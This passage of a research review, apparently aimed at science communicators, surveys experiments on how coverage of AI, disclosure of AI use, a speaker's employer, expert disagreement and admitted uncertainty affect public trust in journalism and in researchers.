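In a June 2023 experiment, 658 Dutch adults were randomly assigned to read one of six articles. Five were about generative AI, which produces text and pictures. One of these was neutral, one alarmist, one reassuring, one about what people might gain, and one about what they might lose. The control group read an article about older workers in the labour market.

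The result was the opposite of what the researchers expected. On a seven-point scale, trust in journalism was 0.44 points (about 0.37 standard deviations) lower among readers of the alarmist article than in the control group, and 0.35 points (about 0.29 standard deviations) lower among readers of the article about losses. The other three AI articles made no clear difference. People who read the warnings did not become less certain whether pictures in the news were real, so uncertainty does not explain the drop.

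Dobber and colleagues had a control group, so unlike Nikolova and Angrisani, they can say that reading these articles lowered trust. But the evidence is not strong. They compared five articles with the control on five outcomes, including cynicism about journalism and plans to use it more, and one or two of those 25 comparisons would probably look significant by chance. They also found no significant difference between the alarmist and neutral articles about AI, so the alarming tone may not have been what lowered trust.

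The warnings were about fake news, so they gave readers a direct reason to doubt the news. An article about errors in cancer screening might leave trust in journalism unchanged. Dobber and colleagues measured trust within the same survey, so it is unclear whether the drop lasted beyond it.

Trusting News' *AI literacy content builds trust and engagement across audiences* reports a more encouraging result for coverage that explains AI. Trusting News, which helps newsrooms earn their audiences' trust, showed 2,039 Americans one of three illustrated cards explaining something about AI. Afterwards, 48% said they trusted the news organisation behind the card more, 43% about the same and 7% less. Even among people with little or no trust in news, 35% reported an increase.

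For these figures, people reported their own change in trust immediately after seeing something useful, and "somewhat more" is an easy, polite answer. Nobody rated the outlet before seeing the card, and no group rated it without seeing one, so the 48% may be well above the true share. Trusting News also promotes this kind of journalism and offers newsrooms templates for it.

The comparison between the cards is more reliable because people were assigned to them at random. Of those who saw the card on what AI can and cannot do, 38% reported more trust after seeing it, compared with 49% for the card on how to spot AI content and 54% for the card on protecting family and friends from AI dangers. If the three groups were about the same size, the 16-point difference between the highest and lowest figures has a margin of error of about 5 points.

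The least effective card was the one closest to what AI researchers usually explain. People responded better to advice they could use, which fits the King's College London survey, where explaining the practical benefits of research was among the most popular ways to earn trust. People apparently did not need to learn much, since 59% said they already knew most of the information. A researcher on a radio programme might gain more trust by telling listeners how to recognise a cloned voice than by describing how a neural network produces one. But the experiment measured trust in the outlet, which listeners may not extend to a guest.

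### Research done with AI

When Anthropic announced its enzyme system, readers had to judge a finding and the claim that AI had made it. Experiments have come close to this situation by telling people that researchers used AI, though usually for part of the work or for writing it up. (News items that AI has written are a separate subject, which *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* reviews.)

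The closest experiment is by Niszczota and Conway, whose 2023 results appear in *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026). They asked 402 Americans who don't work in research to judge a scientist who delegated parts of a project either to a PhD student or to a language model. People thought delegating to the language model was less morally acceptable. They also trusted the scientist less to oversee future projects and expected the work to be less accurate and of lower quality.

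This experiment found lower trust in both the researcher and the finding. But a PhD student is an unusual comparison, because a scientist who gives work to a student is also training them, and people may have disliked the loss of that opportunity. A comparison with ordinary statistical software would separate this objection from doubts about AI.

The result is also old for this subject. In 2023 it was reasonable to expect a language model to make more mistakes than a PhD student. Models have improved a great deal since then, so readers may now expect better work from them but could still object on moral grounds.

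Other experiments concern the use of AI to write research. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), Akpinar and colleagues showed people research abstracts labelled with how much a human or a language model had written. Abstracts written entirely by a model received the lowest ratings for quality and trust. Those written by a human and edited by a model received the highest ratings for clarity.

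People also speculated about who or what had written an abstract when it had no label. A label ended the speculation and increased trust. This seems to conflict with 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises. People and organisations that disclosed their use of AI in those experiments were consistently trusted less, because others saw the use as less legitimate. The loss of trust was smaller among people who already had a positive view of AI.

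The difference may lie in what readers assume when there is no label. If they assume that a human did the work, an AI label lowers their trust. If they already suspect AI, a label that describes limited use can reassure them. Suspicion has probably become more common as more people use these systems, so disclosure may now lower trust less than it used to. Researchers would still have a duty to disclose AI use that matters to the reliability of a finding, even if disclosure lowered trust, because trust that depends on concealment is not warranted.

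AI can also raise trust in scientists by making their work easier to read. *From complexity to clarity* found that people who read simpler, AI-generated summaries of research thought the scientists were more credible and trustworthy. The study attributes this to the simple language, which a good press officer or magazine editor could also provide. It warns that simplification may remove nuance, so readers could trust the scientists more while knowing less about the limits of their results.

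Patients also distinguish between AI that helps people and AI that replaces them. In the survey reported in *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, patients trusted documents about clinical trials most when people prepared them without AI and least when AI prepared them without people. This was not an experiment, and patients may worry more about an error in a document that affects their treatment than about one in a magazine.

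The enzyme story would suit an experiment on reading about AI-driven science. One group could read that an AI agent noticed the DNA repeats, a second could read the same article with a doctoral student in the agent's place, and a third could read about something unrelated. Researchers could ask all three groups how much they trust AI researchers, immediately and a month later, and ask the first two whether they believe the finding. The experiment would need about 300 people per group at the final survey to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as large as Nikolova and Angrisani's medicine gap, and about 1,200 per group for an effect half that size.

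## Experiments on who speaks and how the research is presented

When two articles report different research, readers may trust one more than the other because of the findings, the writing or the people quoted. An experiment can separate these causes by keeping the content the same and changing only the speaker, the speaker's employer or the medium. Few such experiments concern AI, and most of those measure trust in AI systems, so much of the evidence about speakers comes from other sciences.

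### Text, pictures and video

A university can announce the same AI result in a plain paragraph, with a photograph or in a video. In *Media Richness as a Peripheral Cue of Trustworthiness*, Kirkpatrick (2025) used social media posts about publicly funded AI research to test whether the choice matters. A peripheral cue is something people use to judge a message without examining its argument, such as a sharp picture or a large number of likes. A richer medium carries more kinds of signal, as when video adds a voice and a face to the words.

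In Kirkpatrick's experiment, richer posts could seem more trustworthy even when the scientific content was the same. Washington State University's summary of the experiment gives the direction of this effect but not its size or the number of participants, so it is hard to say how much a press office would gain by paying for a video.

The result applies only loosely to television. A video may stand out among plain posts, but every item on a news programme has pictures and sound, so richness cannot make one guest seem more trustworthy than another. Any trust that a video adds is also unwarranted, because the video does not make the research more reliable. A weak laboratory with a good video would benefit as much as a strong one.

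### AI as the subject of an article

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments run in Germany in August 2025. The first used a news article about AI, and the second used AI as the speaker. Both measured trust in the AI system, not in researchers.

In the first experiment, 862 adults read an article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either the benefits of such systems (the progress version) or the possible harm and the question of who would be accountable (the risk version). It also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither. Participants then rated their trust in the AI on a seven-point scale.

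Silva Luna and colleagues conclude that the progress version raised trust by 0.43 points, about a third of a standard deviation. Because of how they set up their statistical model, however, that figure applies only to articles that did not describe the chatbot as either warm or precise. Adding their coefficients gives the difference in trust between each version and the risk article with no such description.

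| Description of the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
| Warm and empathetic | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Precise and objective | +0.48 | +0.43 |

Five of the six versions produced similar levels of trust, and only the risk article without a description produced clearly less. Averaged over the three description conditions, trust was only about 0.14 points higher for the progress article than for the risk article. The pattern is tentative, because the result for the warm description was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the result for the precise description was only just significant. If the pattern holds for broadcasts, a researcher who warns about a medical chatbot could weaken the warning by mentioning how precise the chatbot is.

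People who scored higher on "AI competence" trusted the AI much more. That may be partly because the score combined knowledge and use of AI with how much people liked it, and people who like AI are likely to trust it.

### AI as the speaker

In the second experiment, 868 participants read an article about AI and labour shortages, again in a progress or a risk version, and then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. The chatbot was either "Kai", which had a human picture and a warm manner, or "InfoBot", which had a picture of a computer chip and gave short, factual answers.

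Participants felt more of a personal connection with Kai than with InfoBot, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Their average trust in Kai was slightly lower, but the difference was within the range of chance. Listeners might likewise feel a connection with a warm researcher without trusting them more. But people may find warmth sincere in a person and artificial in a machine, so this result is a weak guide to human speakers.

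Which article people read first made no clear difference to their trust in the chatbot. Those who read the progress version were less afraid, and Silva Luna and colleagues link this to a rise in trust of 0.05 points. They recommend reducing fear early on to improve people's judgements of a chatbot, but an effect of that size would make almost no practical difference.

Silva Luna and colleagues also conclude that readers respond to signs of precision, whereas people in a conversation respond to warmth. They acknowledge that the two experiments also differed in subject and design, so comparing them is not a clean test of this conclusion. A better test would present the same explanation to one group as an article and to another as a conversation.

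### The speaker's employer

Polls in several countries have found less trust in company scientists than in university scientists. The experiments that vary a scientist's employer are about sciences other than AI.

Rutjens, Niehoff and Heine (2022), in *The (im-)moral scientist?*, asked 140 students in Amsterdam to rate invented characters on a seven-point scale. About half rated a scientist who worked for a university, and the rest rated one who worked in the pharmaceutical industry. The university scientist averaged 5.74 for honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness combined, and the industry scientist averaged 4.12. For competence, the averages were 6.20 and 5.93, so the gap between the two scientists was about six times as large for honesty as for competence.

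The gap in rated honesty is more than one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for the effect of a single fact about a person. But the students knew almost nothing else about the scientist, and they had just rated a "typical scientist", which probably drew their attention to the employer. The employer would probably matter less to someone watching an interview, who can also judge what the scientist says.

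For *Public perception of scientists* (2023), Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum showed 1,005 American adults five pairs of invented scientists in March 2020 and asked which scientist in each pair should join a local board of scientific advisers. The scientists' sex, ethnicity, field and employer varied at random. Half the participants also saw each scientist's political party. Because the traits varied independently, the researchers could calculate how much each one changed a scientist's chance of being chosen.

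Participants who did not see the party were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a university scientist than a government one. The scientist's field mattered more. Participants were 16 to 31 points more likely to choose a physicist, medical scientist or environmental scientist than an economist. The experiment did not include computer science, so it cannot show where an AI researcher would rank.

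Forced choices make differences look large, since even a slight preference decides the outcome. The differences were smaller when participants rated each scientist's trustworthiness. Participants thought industry scientists cared less about the public's interests than government scientists did. The preference for university scientists came from Democrats, while Republicans preferred scientists from industry. A caption that names an AI company might therefore reduce trust among some American viewers and increase it among others.

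An interviewer may also raise a conflict of interest directly. In experiments reported in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), allegations of a conflict of interest changed people's attitudes to a scientist's claim, but allegations of sloppy work or a poor education did not. That seems a bad way to judge research, since sloppy work is at least as good a reason for doubt. However, the paper also cites an experiment in which the quality of the methods mattered much more than who paid for the work.

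People who distrust a researcher do not always act on that distrust. According to *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017), earlier experiments found that disclosing industry funding lowered trust in medical researchers but did little to reduce patients' willingness to join the researchers' trials. A viewer might also distrust a researcher from an AI company and still use the company's chatbot.

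### Disagreement between experts

Reporters often add a critical comment from a second expert. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who the critic is. They wrote 16 news items of about 50 words on subjects such as the flight of the northern black swift. In each item, one scientist made a claim and another called the findings debatable. The critic worked in either the relevant field or a different one, and either had or lacked a vested interest, such as a job at a company that the finding might harm.

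The three experiments had 105 psychology students, 110 people from 22 countries and 105 Australians. In all three, participants trusted the first scientist 0.5 to 0.7 points less, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the critic worked in the relevant field. The critic's vested interest made a difference only among the students, who trusted the first scientist 0.27 points more when the critic had one.

In the third experiment, participants also rated the critic. They trusted critics with a vested interest about a point less than those without one, but a critic's vested interest did not increase their trust in the first scientist. Suppose a university researcher reports a fault in a chatbot and an expert from the company that makes it calls the result debatable. If the experiment's finding carries over to this case, viewers who learn where the critic works may trust the critic less without trusting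 the researcher any more.

Every item included a critic, so van Antwerpen and colleagues could not measure how much the disagreement itself reduced trust. When a relevant expert disputes a claim, it is reasonable to believe the claim less, but harder to justify trusting the scientist less, because an honest and careful person can be wrong. The critics also gave no reasons, whereas viewers of the Lighthill debate could hear each side's case and the replies to it, and might have respected both speakers more for arguing well.

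### Admitted uncertainty

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested whether admitting to uncertainty loses the audience's trust, as some researchers worry it will. In their experiment, 10,519 people saw COVID-19 statistics either as a single number or with a range. The range had no effect on trust in the source, though it may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy.

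This is close to ideal, because people should be less sure of an uncertain number but have no reason to think worse of someone who is open about the uncertainty.

Controversy over a subject may not change how people respond to uncertainty about it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, using texts on subjects including climate change and immigration. People's existing beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty. AI researchers therefore have little reason to expect that people who dislike AI will react especially badly to a margin of error.

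Ranges like these suit some AI results well. A researcher who asked a chatbot 50 questions and got 15 dangerous answers could say that the true rate is probably between 19% and 44%. But AI researchers are often uncertain about more basic things, such as why a system behaves as it does or what the next one will be able to do. A listener who accepts a margin of error may be much more disturbed to hear that the people who built a system cannot explain it.

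### Warnings on disputed subjects

A scientist's choice of subject can affect what people think of the scientist. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) showed 808 Americans an excerpt from a newspaper opinion piece by an invented scientist, who warned about marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather without recommending any policy.

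Participants thought Wilson more conservative when he warned about marijuana and more liberal when he warned about climate change, though on average they placed him near the political centre. The fairest comparisons of his credibility are between subjects for which he had the same expertise. Participants rated him about 0.4 standard deviations less credible on marijuana than on flu when he was a public health expert, and about as credible on climate change as on severe weather when he was a meteorologist.

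Speaking on a disputed subject therefore did not always reduce Wilson's credibility. Across all participants, assumptions about his politics did not explain the losses either. But those assumptions did affect how credible he seemed to people with strong views of their own. When he warned about marijuana, seeming more conservative made him more credible to conservatives and less credible to liberals.

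People may also judge a whole profession by one prominent source. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023) tested the effect of telling Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Learning of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general slightly, and their trust in *Nature* considerably more. Biden supporters' trust in scientists did not clearly change. A famous AI researcher who campaigns for a candidate could also lower trust in colleagues who have never mentioned politics, at least among the candidate's opponents.

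### Applying these results to AI researchers

These results may apply to AI because most people know little about any scientist they see in the news and have to rely on the same few facts, such as the scientist's employer and what the scientist stands to gain. Consistent with this argument, Americans rated AI scientists higher for competence than for trustworthiness, as the Amsterdam students did with the pharmaceutical scientist. One possible explanation is that Americans were thinking of company employees, but the ratings don't prove this.

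The comparison is weakest on politics. American liberals and conservatives disagree much less about AI scientists than about climate scientists, so Americans can probably infer less about a speaker's politics from a warning about AI than they could from a warning about marijuana in 2015. That could change, since opinion of AI companies has begun to divide by party.

AI researchers in the news have commercial interests more often than researchers in many other fields, and those interests are harder to interpret. A drug company clearly benefits when its scientist praises a drug. But when a scientist at an AI company warns that AI could be catastrophic, one viewer may admire the scientist for speaking against the company's interests, while another may suspect that the warning is an advertisement for how powerful the company's systems are. None of these experiments included a company scientist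 who warned about the company's own technology.

Many prominent AI researchers work for both a university and a company, so they fit neither of the Amsterdam descriptions. Researchers could easily test how much this matters by filming one interview and showing it to randomly chosen groups with the caption "professor", "scientist at an AI company" or both. Only the caption would vary, so any difference in trust would come from it.

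The employer effect is the most likely to have the same direction for AI researchers, because polls already show low confidence in AI companies. It would probably be smaller than among the Amsterdam students. The results on numerical uncertainty may also apply to AI researchers.

### Researchers whom audiences already know

Participants had never heard of Dave Wilson before the experiment, and they read him only once. Many people who follow AI have seen the same few researchers for years and already have an opinion of them, so one more interview may change little. Earlier interviews may have helped form that opinion, but an experiment with an unknown speaker cannot measure how much.

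Small effects can build up or fade. Suppose each monthly appearance raises a viewer's trust by 0.05 standard deviations. If none of the gain faded, 20 appearances would raise trust by one standard deviation. If half of the accumulated gain faded between appearances, the total would never exceed 0.1 standard deviations. An experiment that measures trust a few minutes after one appearance would give the same result in both cases.

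Familiarity may also affect trust differently from a first impression. In *Trustworthy AI and trustworthy communication*, a training video for people who communicate about AI in farming, Kirkpatrick says that regular videos or podcasts can create a parasocial relationship, in which audience members feel they know someone who does not know them. Kirkpatrick says people tend to trust someone they feel they know in this way, but the video offers this as advice and does not test it. Participants who felt closer to Kai did not trust it more, though they had known Kai for only a few minutes.

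*They never appear on TV and if they have* (2025) reports a survey in South Africa and Germany on what makes a publicly visible scientist trustworthy. Most answers concerned qualities such as expertise and integrity, but a few respondents gave visibility itself as a reason for distrust. One preferred a panel of scientists to an individual, because "you can fool the average person, but you cannot fool your peers". Because these were written comments, they show that such distrust exists but not how common it is.

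Audiences can also judge a well-known researcher by their record. Someone who has listened to the same guest for five years may remember which forecasts came true and whether the guest admitted the mistakes. That record is better evidence of trustworthiness than a job title or a warm voice, though people may remember a dramatic forecast and forget the cautious ones.
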